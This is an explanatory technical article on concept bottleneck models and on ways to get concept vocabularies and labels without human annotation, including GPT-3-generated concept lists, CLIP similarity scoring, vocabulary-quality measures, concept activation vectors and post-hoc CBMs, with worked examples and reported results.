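# Obtaining concept annotations for interpretable models when the training data lacks them

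## What concept labels do in an interpretable model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first estimates which concepts are present in an input, then predicts the answer only from those estimates. A concept is a property or part that a person can name and check in the input. Given a photograph of a bird, a CBM estimates whether the belly is yellow, whether the wings are black, and so on down a fixed list, then uses these estimates to predict the species. A user can see which concepts produced an answer and correct any that are wrong. An ordinary image classifier allows neither, because it predicts the species directly from pixels.

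Some face and animal recognition systems already worked this way in 2009, before the design was called a concept bottleneck model (CBM), but neural networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design by showing how to turn a modern network into a CBM with little loss of accuracy. It also identified the design's main drawback, which is that someone has to supply the concepts for the training examples. Most datasets include answers, such as a species or a diagnosis, but no concept labels.

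### Two parts and two losses

A CBM computes $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The concept extractor, $g$, takes an input $x$ and returns $k$ numbers, one per concept. It is usually a backbone (a network already trained on other images) with a new layer on top that has one output for each concept. The final classifier, $f$, is often a single linear layer and turns the $k$ concept values into the answer, $\hat{y}$. Since $f$ never receives the image, it can use only the information in those $k$ values.

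Each training example needs an input $x$, its concept labels $c$ and the right answer $y$. The concept loss penalises the extractor when its predictions differ from the concept labels. For a concept that is either present or absent, this loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true value. If the label is "present", a predicted probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a predicted probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The task loss penalises errors in the final answer in the same way.

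Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the losses. Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels, fits $f$ to the true concept labels as its inputs, and connects the two only afterwards. In sequential training $g$ comes first, and $f$ then learns from the outputs of $g$, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

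where $L_Y$ is the task loss, $L_{C_j}$ the loss for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores concepts; as it grows without limit the result approaches sequential training. On a bird identification task with 200 species, the independent and sequential models got about 24% of test photographs wrong, the joint model 20%, and a standard network 17.5%. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the CBMs matched or slightly beat the standard network.

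The joint model does better on birds because the task loss can change the concepts to help separate the species. These changes are also one source of leakage, which is information about the answer that concept values carry beyond what the concepts' names mean.

The concept loss can't be dropped, because only concept labels tie one of the extractor's outputs to "yellow belly" and another to "black wings". If we swap those two outputs in a trained CBM, and swap the matching weights in the final classifier, every prediction stays the same, so the task loss cannot distinguish the two models. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, make the general point that supervision from the answers alone can leave the learned concepts radically different from the intended ones.

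### A bird with four concepts

Suppose a small CBM distinguishes two yellow birds, the American goldfinch and the yellow warbler, using four concepts and the made-up weights below. Its input is a photograph of a goldfinch whose wings are in deep shade. Each concept's contribution to a class score is the extractor's value for that concept times its weight for that class, and the class score is the sum of these contributions.

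| Concept | Extractor's value | Goldfinch weight | Contribution | Warbler weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow belly | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 | +3 | +2.7 |
| black wings | 0.1 | +3 | +0.3 | −2 | −0.2 |
| cone-shaped beak | 0.6 | +1 | +0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| streaked breast | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | +2 | +0.4 |
| **Class score** | | | **1.6** | | **2.3** |

The model predicts yellow warbler, with a probability of about 67% after a softmax. The last column shows that the main reason is the yellow belly. The table also shows that the extractor gave "black wings" a value of only 0.1, although a person who looks closely can see that the wings are black. Setting that value to 1 raises its goldfinch contribution to +3 and lowers its warbler contribution to −2. The scores become 4.3 for goldfinch and 0.5 for warbler, and the model now predicts goldfinch with a probability of about 98%.

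Correcting a concept value by hand like this is called an intervention. It is useful when a concept is easier to judge than the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives the example of a bird's black wings, which are easier to recognize than its species. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing the model's concept values with the human labels. On the knee x-rays, which are graded for severity from 0 to 3, supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

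*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear final classifier on 22 skin concepts to tell malignant from benign lesions. "Ulcer" received a weight of +1.19 toward malignant and "telangiectasia" (small widened blood vessels) received +1.02, both of which make clinical sense. "Scar" received −0.71, toward benign, which is doubtful because a skin cancer that returns often appears near the scar of its earlier removal. A dermatologist can spot this problem from the list of weights without running the model.

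### What the labels cost

Most research on CBMs has used one collection of bird photographs, CUB. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on these models published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB, while 22 used the next most common dataset, a set of animal pictures called AwA2. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes CUB as 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups such as belly colour and bill shape. CBM papers commonly use a version cleaned by Koh and colleagues, which keeps 112 of these attributes and gives all birds of a species the same labels.

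Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, labelled the attributes in CUB. One worker, not a bird expert, answered the questions for each photograph. A companion paper, *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* (Wah, Branson and colleagues), reports an average of 7.64 seconds per attribute question, with a wide spread. At that rate, 28 questions on each of 11,788 photographs take about 700 hours. That is probably an underestimate, because choosing among fifteen belly colours is slower than answering yes or no. Asking about all 312 attributes one by one would take about 7,800 hours.

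Medical images need specialist annotators, who are scarcer. For SkinCon, a dermatologist with six years of experience considered 48 concepts for each of 3,230 photographs, which amounts to roughly 155,000 judgements. Even so, 26 of the 48 concepts appeared in fewer than 50 of those images, which leaves few examples to learn from. According to Skirzyński and colleagues, a task with $m$ concepts costs $m$ times as much to annotate. This cost arises only once, because a trained CBM predicts the concepts of new inputs.

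### The vocabulary and the labels are separate problems

A dataset without concepts can lack both a concept vocabulary, which is the list of concept names the model may use, and concept labels, which give the value of each concept for each example. CUB's makers took their vocabulary from an online tool for identifying birds and then paid for the labels. The SkinCon dermatologists consulted a standard textbook and agreed on a list of clinical terms before anyone labelled an image. Someone with bird photographs and a good field guide has a vocabulary but no labels, while a new field of medicine may have neither.

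The distinction between concept names and their values matters because some substitutes for human work supply only one of them. A language model can propose "yellow belly" as a useful concept for goldfinches without seeing any of the dataset's photographs, but this doesn't establish whether the belly is visible in a particular photograph. A vision-language model (VLM), meaning any model that relates images to text, can estimate this if given the phrase. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes building CBMs with VLMs in two steps: generate a vocabulary if none exists, then obtain values for every concept in it. Another dataset that people have already labelled supplies both names and values, but only for its own concepts. Some methods instead search a trained network for recurring features and then try to name them, so the user cannot fix the vocabulary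 in advance.

The two gaps also produce different errors. A vocabulary can omit the only concept that distinguishes two species, or include one that a photograph can't show, such as a bird's song. Even when a concept is well chosen, its labels can be wrong.

### CLIP's shared space

Many of the machine-made labels in this field come from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder that turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. Both vectors are in the same space, so we can compare them to measure how well a phrase fits an image.

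The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. CLIP scales its vectors to length one, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product. For example, in two dimensions, suppose an image is at (0.6, 0.8), the phrase "yellow belly" is at (0.8, 0.6) and the phrase "black wings" is at (−0.6, 0.8). The first phrase scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, so "yellow belly" fits the image better.

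Training arranges the space through a matching game. From a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, CLIP learns to raise the cosine of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. For images $x_i$ and captions $y_j$, half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)},$$

and the other half swaps the roles of image and text. The temperature $\tau$ ends up at 1/100, which makes small differences count for a lot: a caption whose cosine is 0.03 higher than another's gets about twenty times the probability.

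CLIP's raw score is the cosine between an image vector and a text vector, not the probability that a concept is present. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy completely separate regions of the space, with centres 0.82 apart when every vector has length one. Even a fitting caption therefore tends to score well below 1. A cosine of 0.25 for "yellow belly" is hard to interpret without knowing how other images score for the same phrase, or how other phrases score for the same image. CLIP's training also rewards telling whole captions apart, which is a different task from detecting a single attribute such as a yellow belly.

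### Checking concept values against people

The obvious way to test a concept value, whether from CLIP or a trained CBM, is to compare it with a human label. Concept accuracy, the share of values that match, can be misleadingly high for rare concepts. If one photograph in ten shows a streaked breast, a model that always outputs "absent" is 90% accurate but never detects the concept. Three other measures are more informative. Precision is the share of examples marked "present" that really have the concept. Recall is the share of examples with the concept that the model marks "present". The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC needs no cut-off between present and absent, which makes it convenient for similarity scores.

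How well a model appears to predict concepts can depend on the measure used. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a standard CBM on CUB's original per-photograph labels. Its concept accuracy was 80%, but its AUC was only 0.64.

An extractor can score high on all of these measures without detecting the feature its label names. If every goldfinch in the data carries the label "black wings", the extractor can get the label right by recognising goldfinches from their heads. Saralajew and colleagues point out that this affects interventions, because the final classifier learns its weights from the values the extractor actually produces. If the "black wings" value in practice tracks the head, the classifier learns how much weight to give the head. A person who inspects the wings and corrects the value then gives the classifier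 a number that means something different from what it learned. Koh and colleagues saw something similar in an x-ray model trained jointly with a very small $\lambda$, whose concepts aligned poorly with the human labels. Replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error.

An explanation like "class A because of concept B" is only as good as the evidence that the model's B is what people mean by B. For a CBM trained on careful human labels, the training data provides part of that evidence. When another model wrote the labels, or also chose the concepts, the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

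## Writing the list of concepts

Even a dataset with no concept labels has class names, such as "American goldfinch" or "truck". Most methods for building a CBM without human annotators start from these names and prompt a language model to describe what each class looks like. The descriptions come from the language model's training text, not from the dataset's images, so they need to be filtered.

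### Three prompts and five filters

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) described a method that several later papers reuse. For each class, they used three separate prompts to ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising the class, the things that usually appear near it, and its superclasses. Each prompt includes two fixed examples to show the format, so a new dataset requires only its class names. They ran every prompt twice and pooled the answers.

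The first prompt produces parts and properties. For "scuba diver", GPT-3 listed a mask and breathing apparatus, a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank. The second produces surroundings, such as a gas station for a car, and the third produces broader categories, such as "fish" for a tench. Including surroundings as concepts can raise accuracy on ordinary photographs, but a classifier that depends on gas stations to recognize cars may fail on a car in a field. For the bird photographs in CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the first prompt.

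The pooled list is long and repetitive, so five filters shorten it. Two of them compare phrases by the cosine similarity of their text vectors, combining CLIP's text encoder with a sentence encoder. The table shows each filter's effect on the list for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with examples from the class "automobile" where possible.

| Filter | Examples of what it removed | Concepts left |
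|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3's pooled answers) | | 177 |
| Longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Similarity to a class name above 0.85 | "car", "a car", "cars", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Similarity to another concept above 0.9 | "4 wheels" (keeping "four wheels"), "a gasoline station" (keeping "a gas station") | 154 |
| Weak CLIP scores on the training images | "passengers", "several seats inside", "windows all around" | 147 |
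| Extractor's values match CLIP's scores poorly | "a wheel" | 142 |

The last two filters need images. The fourth takes the five training images that CLIP scores highest for a concept and drops the concept if their average score is below a cut-off, which was 0.25 for CIFAR-10. The fifth runs after the extractor has learned to reproduce CLIP's scores. Both depend on what CLIP can recognise, so they can drop concepts that the images do contain. For example, the fourth filter removed "legs" and "long legs" from the list for a dataset full of horses, deer and dogs.

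Without any filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car", which don't explain the prediction. With the filters, "four wheels" and "a steering wheel" had the largest weights. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.6% to 86.3%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the filters cut the list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380. Oikarinen and colleagues designed the filters so that the model would be easier to read and take less computation to train, and chose most of the thresholds by trial and error.

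### Choosing phrases from a large pool

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) collects far more text and focuses on choosing from it. Its method, LaBo, has GPT-3 describe the look, colour, pattern and shape of each class until it has 500 sentences per class, at a cost of about 20 US cents. A smaller language model cuts the sentences into phrases, so "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". LaBo then removes class names or replaces them with a broader word, so the leaves of "the orange dahlia" become the leaves of "the flower".

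This leaves a pool $S_y$ of phrases for each class $y$. LaBo picks a subset $C_y$, by default 50 phrases, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$F(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) \;+\; \beta \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(s, c).$$

The first term is discriminability: a phrase should fit few classes. To compute $D(c)$, LaBo averages the CLIP similarity between phrase $c$ and the training images of each class, and rescales these averages so that they add up to 1. If $p(y'|c)$ is the resulting share of class $y'$, then

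$$D(c) = \sum_{y'} p(y'|c) \log p(y'|c),$$

which is lowest when all classes have equal shares. Suppose there are two classes, and "black wings" has an average similarity of 0.30 to goldfinches and 0.20 to warblers. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and $D$ is −0.67. If "yellow belly" has an average similarity of 0.25 to both, its $D$ is −0.69, so "black wings" is slightly better.

The second term is coverage, where $\phi$ is the cosine similarity between the text vectors of two phrases. For every phrase $s$ in the pool, LaBo finds the most similar chosen phrase, then sums these similarities. Discriminability alone could fill the goldfinch's list with fifty versions of "black wings", while coverage alone might keep "has feathers", which is true of every bird. Yang and colleagues tune the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each dataset to balance the two terms.

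The sum is submodular, meaning that a phrase adds less to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, but for submodular functions, a greedy search that adds the best remaining phrase at each step comes within a constant factor of the best possible set.

Across 11 datasets, this selection helped most when there was little training data. With one training image per class, the chosen phrases gave an average accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 59.2% for phrases drawn at random from the same pool. With all the training images, the figures were 85.7% and 85.1%. Taking the phrases most similar to a class's images gave 54.6% in the one-image test, which was worse than drawing them at random, probably because such phrases repeat one another.

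CLIP matched the phrases LaBo selected to images less accurately than it matched randomly chosen ones. Crowd workers looked at the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each phrase and marked those that the phrase described. They marked 14.1% of the images for LaBo's phrases and 22.5% for the random ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the selection's preference for varied and specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. A phrase's CLIP scores can therefore separate the classes well even when they don't reflect its meaning.

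### Making the list short enough to read

LaBo uses 50 phrases per class, so it needs 10,000 for CUB's 200 species, too many for anyone to check. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, looked for the smallest list that still works. They asked GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class, then searched the resulting pool in three steps.

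The search begins with $K$ adjustable vectors of the same length as CLIP's, where $K$ is the number of concepts wanted. Training moves these vectors to separate the classes as well as possible. Left alone, they could drift to places in CLIP's space where no phrase lies, so the loss has a second part:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sqrt{(E_j - \mu)^\top S^{-1} (E_j - \mu)}.$$

$L_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the class labels and $E_j$ is the $j$-th vector. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $E_j$ lies from the average phrase vector $\mu$, relative to the spread of the phrase vectors in that direction. The matrix $S$ describes this spread. The second step replaces each vector with the most similar phrase not yet used. Finally, a new linear classifier is trained to predict the class from the CLIP scores of the $K$ chosen phrases.

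On CUB, 32 phrases chosen this way gave 60.3% accuracy, about the same as LaBo with 200 phrases (60.9%). Accuracy fell to 31.7% with 8 phrases and rose to 65.2% with 312.

A list this short only works if each concept value carries a lot of information. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a CBM on present/absent labels from an object detector and let each prediction use only five concepts. On the same birds, accuracy kept rising from 38.6% with their best 50 concepts to 76.5% with the full list of 370. Part of the difference from the CLIP-based result is probably that a graded CLIP score carries more information than a present/absent label, though the extra information may not concern the named concept.

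### Revising the list while fitting the model

The methods described so far fix the list of concepts before training the classifier, so if the language model leaves out a useful concept, the CBM can't use it. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) instead keep a short list, often about five concepts, and repeatedly try to improve it.

Their method, BC-LLM, first has a language model write down key phrases for every training example, such as "chronic kidney disease" for a doctor's note. It uses the most predictive phrases to draft an initial list. Then it goes through the list again and again, and for each concept it

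1. drops the concept and finds which key phrases best predict the answer alongside the remaining concepts, using a random half of the data;
2. shows these phrases to the language model, which proposes replacements as questions, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?";
3. has the language model answer the new questions for every example;
4. accepts or rejects a replacement by testing it on the other half of the data.

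In the simplest version, with one candidate at a time, the probability of accepting it is

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y_{\text{rest}} \mid y_S, \text{new list}, X)}{p(y_{\text{rest}} \mid y_S, \text{old list}, X)}\right\},$$

where $X$ stands for the inputs, $y_S$ for the answers in the half used for proposals and $y_{\text{rest}}$ for the answers in the other half. If the new list makes the held-out answers more probable, it always replaces the old one. If it makes them half as probable, it still has a 50% chance, which keeps the search from getting stuck. Splitting the data is a compromise. A language model that saw no data would propose many irrelevant concepts, and one that saw all of it would leave nothing to test its proposals on.

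Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure settles on the best-predicting lists as the data grows, even if the language model's initial beliefs are poor. They also tested it on 37 families of birds, with a separate task for each family, and didn't tell the language model that the task was to identify species. BC-LLM averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for a list written in one pass from the key phrases and 65.8% for a CBM trained on CUB's human labels. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so this is weak evidence that revision beats a single pass.

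In a test with hospital records, BC-LLM was used to improve a hospital's existing model, which predicted from lab values and similar data whether heart failure patients would be readmitted. BC-LLM added four concepts from doctors' notes, which raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. Four clinicians rated the relevance of its concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or less for concepts from the other methods. BC-LLM also returns many sampled lists, and the share of lists that include a concept shows how firmly the data supports it. "History of drug use" appeared in 76% of the lists and "uncontrolled diabetes" in 41%.

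### Databases, reference works and experts

Before language models were good enough to write concept lists, some CBMs took their vocabulary from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that links words such as "car" and "wheel". It works best for common single words, so to look up "great white shark", Oikarinen and colleagues had to search for "great", "white" and "shark" separately. On four of their five datasets, accuracy with ConceptNet's lists was still within about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy with GPT-3's. On the fifth, CUB, it was 2.2%, compared with 74.3% for GPT-3's list, because ConceptNet has nothing on species such as the groove-billed ani.

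Reference works cover more, and Yang and colleagues also ran LaBo on ImageNet with phrases from Wikipedia and from the definitions in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. With all the training data, the results for GPT-3, Wikipedia and WordNet phrases differed by less than 0.2 points, but crowd workers found GPT-3's phrases to be more accurate descriptions. The text vectors of the Wikipedia and WordNet phrases were closer to those of the class names, which suggests that these phrases often restate the name instead of describing the object.

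Lists based on field guides, textbooks or specialists' knowledge, like those of CUB and SkinCon, don't necessarily give the best accuracy. Yan and colleagues compared 312 of CUB's attributes with 312 phrases from GPT-3, using CLIP to score both. Accuracy was 52.6% with the attributes and 65.2% with the phrases. But a field guide is written for people who look at birds, and its terms have settled meanings that a user can check.

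Another option is to skip the class names and use one general list for every task. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, with each of four image classifiers, a general list gave 2 to 3 points more accuracy than a language model's list. But general lists can lack specialised terms. Shi and colleagues trained a version of their model with a fixed list of 15,000 concepts and tested it on CUB without any training on birds. It reached 36.3%, while CLIP alone reached 62.3%. They suspect missing bird attributes are part of the reason.

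### Entries that don't belong

LaBo's published examples include many concepts that no image can show. One of the three highest-weighted concepts for the Arctic tern is that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia. One for the Gulfstream IV, a business jet, is "first flown in 1985". The top three for the Barberton daisy include a scientific name, which is also the wrong one because it belongs to the dandelion. One for the tiger lily is a Latin species name, which passes a filter for English class names but still reveals the class. Crowd workers marked only 4.8% of LaBo's concepts as non-visual, but they found another 8.0% nonsensical and 10.2% to contain words they didn't know.

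Some concepts are linked to the wrong class only when the classifier learns its weights. One of LaBo's top concepts for "horse" is a large bed in the back for carrying cargo. GPT-3 presumably wrote this about trucks, and the classifier then learned to use it to recognise horses. Checking each class's list before training would not catch this.

Words with two meanings can cause errors in both the language model and the text encoder. When asked about the flower "bishop of Llandaff", GPT-3 wrote about bishops. Yang and colleagues reduced such errors by adding the word "flower" to the prompt. The text encoder can confuse meanings even if the vocabulary is fine. The model in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* matches class names to concepts by the similarity of their text vectors. With a vocabulary of 20,000 common English words, it linked the class "drake", a male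 duck, to "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician Drake than with the bird. It also linked the African grey, a parrot, to "Ethiopian" and "Tanzania". These links contributed only about 0.01% of the total score, and "duck" was still among the top concepts for "drake", but a user who sees "Rihanna" in the explanation for a duck has good reason to doubt the rest. Such links were much less of a problem with a list written for ImageNet.

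Missing concepts are harder to notice than wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues found that some of their model's errors came from missing concepts, and note that telling two snake species apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to put into words. They suggest that language models might work best with a human expert.

Most of these examples come from GPT-3, and newer language models probably make fewer factual mistakes. But they can't resolve an ambiguous class name without more context, and their answers to the same prompt still vary.

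### Different runs give different lists

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompts produce a different vocabulary each time. To measure this variation, Shi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and the three prompts from label-free CBM to generate five vocabularies for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Each run produced an average of 26.4 different concepts per class, and the filters on length, class names and duplicates cut this to 17.5.

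To compare two vocabularies, they paired concepts whose text vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.75, using each concept at most once. The overlap is the number of pairs divided by the number of distinct concepts across both vocabularies, counting each pair as one concept. It averaged 0.48 over the ten possible comparisons. For two vocabularies of equal size, that means about 65% of the concepts in each have a counterpart in the other.

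Task accuracy hardly reflects this variation. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated their ImageNet vocabulary a second time, accuracy went from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the two models could rely on quite different concepts, with different weights, for the same image. If a dermatologist used such a model to learn which signs matter for a diagnosis, part of the answer would depend on which run produced the list.

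### Rating a list before training

Since many different lists give similar accuracy, it would help to be able to compare them in some other way. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a measure that requires images and a VLM but no trained CBM. They compute the similarity between each image and each concept, subtract the mean over the training data and divide by the standard deviation. For image $i$ and concept $k$, call the result $c_{ik}$. A softmax turns an image's values into shares that add up to 1, and the measure is the entropy of these shares:

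$$p_{ik} = \frac{e^{c_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ij}}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_k p_{ik} \log p_{ik}.$$

Entropy is low when a few concepts have most of the total. With three concepts, the values 3, 0 and 0 give an entropy of 0.37, and three equal values give the maximum, 1.10. Tapli and colleagues average $H_i$ over all images. In a second version, they first average the concept values within each class, to see whether the vocabulary suits the classes. A longer list can have higher entropy just because it is longer, so they keep only the 100 highest values each time, which makes the maximum 4.605.

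They compared relevant vocabularies with terms from Wikipedia's article on Roman law and with random strings of letters. The relevant vocabularies were GPT-3 lists for ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) and Places365 (photographs of scenes), and human-made attributes for CUB. The table gives the average entropy per image with two VLMs, CLIP and the newer SAIL. Lower entropy is supposed to be better.

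| Dataset and VLM | Relevant concepts | Roman-law terms | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| Places365, SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| CUB, SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| ImageNet100, CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| Places365, CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |
| CUB, CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |

With SAIL, the measure ranks the relevant lists clearly above Roman law on the first two datasets. With CLIP, it barely separates them from Roman law, and on Places365 and CUB it ranks Roman law slightly higher. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the measure works across a range of VLMs, but these results support that only for SAIL. They do warn that users should judge a vocabulary separately for each VLM.

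It is also imprecise for removing individual concepts. One test mixed random strings into CUB's attributes and repeatedly removed whichever entry lowered the entropy most. Only 17.9% of the removed entries were random strings, and the rest were genuine bird attributes.

The measure assumes that good explanations are sparse, with only a few concepts standing out for any image. That is plausible for scenes, where "a bathtub" applies to few photographs. It suits birds less well, since every bird has a belly colour, a bill shape and a wing pattern, and shares most of them with other species. This may be why CUB's attributes score only a little better than Roman law even with SAIL. Sparsity is also easy to achieve without being helpful, since a vocabulary of class names would probably score very well even though it would explain nothing.

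## Learning concepts from another labelled dataset

One source of labels for a concept vocabulary is a different dataset whose images people have already labelled with concepts. To estimate whether a photograph shows stripes, we can take pictures of striped things from any collection, see where a network places them in its feature space, and check whether the photograph lands in the same area. This needs far fewer labels than a standard CBM, but it only works if the network represents stripes similarly in both datasets.

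### A concept as a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, a direction in a network's feature space that stands for one concept. To find the direction for "striped":

1. collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs;
2. run both sets through the trained network and record the features at one layer;
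3. fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of features;
4. keep the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

The network itself doesn't change. Kim and colleagues used these directions to study existing classifiers, with a method called TCAV. If $h_k(f(x))$ is the network's score for class $k$ given the features $f(x)$, and $v$ is the concept's direction scaled to length one, then

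$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

measures how fast the score for "zebra" rises as the features move in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Kim and colleagues needed only 30 photographs per concept, found with an image search, to show that a network's "dumbbell" class depended on arms. But any two sets of images produce a direction, even if both sets are random. The researchers therefore refit each direction, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and discard the concept unless its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

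A direction that passes this test can still capture more than the concept it is labelled with. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the example CEOs wore suits. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such concept vectors entangled. Suppose that most of the striped examples are zebras on grass, and that in two dimensions the "striped" direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the "grass" direction is (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.96, so moving an image's features one unit towards "striped" also raises its "grass" value by 0.96. Any measured effect of stripes then includes most of the effect of grass.

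A network trained only on answers may also lack a clear direction for some concepts. Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers of this kind to an ordinary network's features. The classifiers' concept predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the human labels, compared with 0.84 for a CBM's predictions.

### Broden

The most common source of labelled concept images is Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets in *Network Dissection* (2017). It has 1,197 concepts, in categories ranging from 11 colours to 584 kinds of object. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) reports that it contains 63,305 images. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, but textures and scenes have one label for the whole image. A program assigned the colour labels.

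Broden merges labels that share an English word and ignores positions such as "left", so a concept like "leg" can cover things that look quite different. A black pixel that one of the original datasets labels "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Every concept has at least ten images, but the number varies a lot, with an average of 854 for a part and 38 for a scene.

### The post-hoc CBM

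Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used concept activation vectors to turn a trained network into a CBM. For each concept $i$, they take 50 images with the concept and 50 without it and fit a linear classifier to get the direction $c_i$. They then project the features of every target image onto each direction:

$$f_C^{(i)}(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), c_i \rangle}{\|c_i\|^2}.$$

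If an image's features are (2, 1) and the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), its "striped" value is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. These values are not probabilities and can be negative.

The final classifier $g$ is linear, with weights $w$, and learns from the concept values and the class labels $y$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(g(f_C(x)), y)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{N_c K}\Big(\alpha \|w\|_1 + (1-\alpha)\|w\|_2^2\Big),$$

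where $N_c$ is the number of concepts, $K$ the number of classes and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the penalty falls almost entirely on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The target images need class labels but no concept labels.

If the borrowed concepts aren't enough for the task, a hybrid version adds a second linear classifier, $r$, that reads the backbone's features directly. Training keeps $g$ and the concept directions fixed and fits only $r$:

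$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x)),\, y\big)\big].$$

The concept weights stay the same, but they no longer account for the whole answer, because $r$ can use anything in the features.

| Dataset (measure) | Original network | Post-hoc CBM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| COCO-Stuff, everyday objects (mean average precision) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
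| CUB (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

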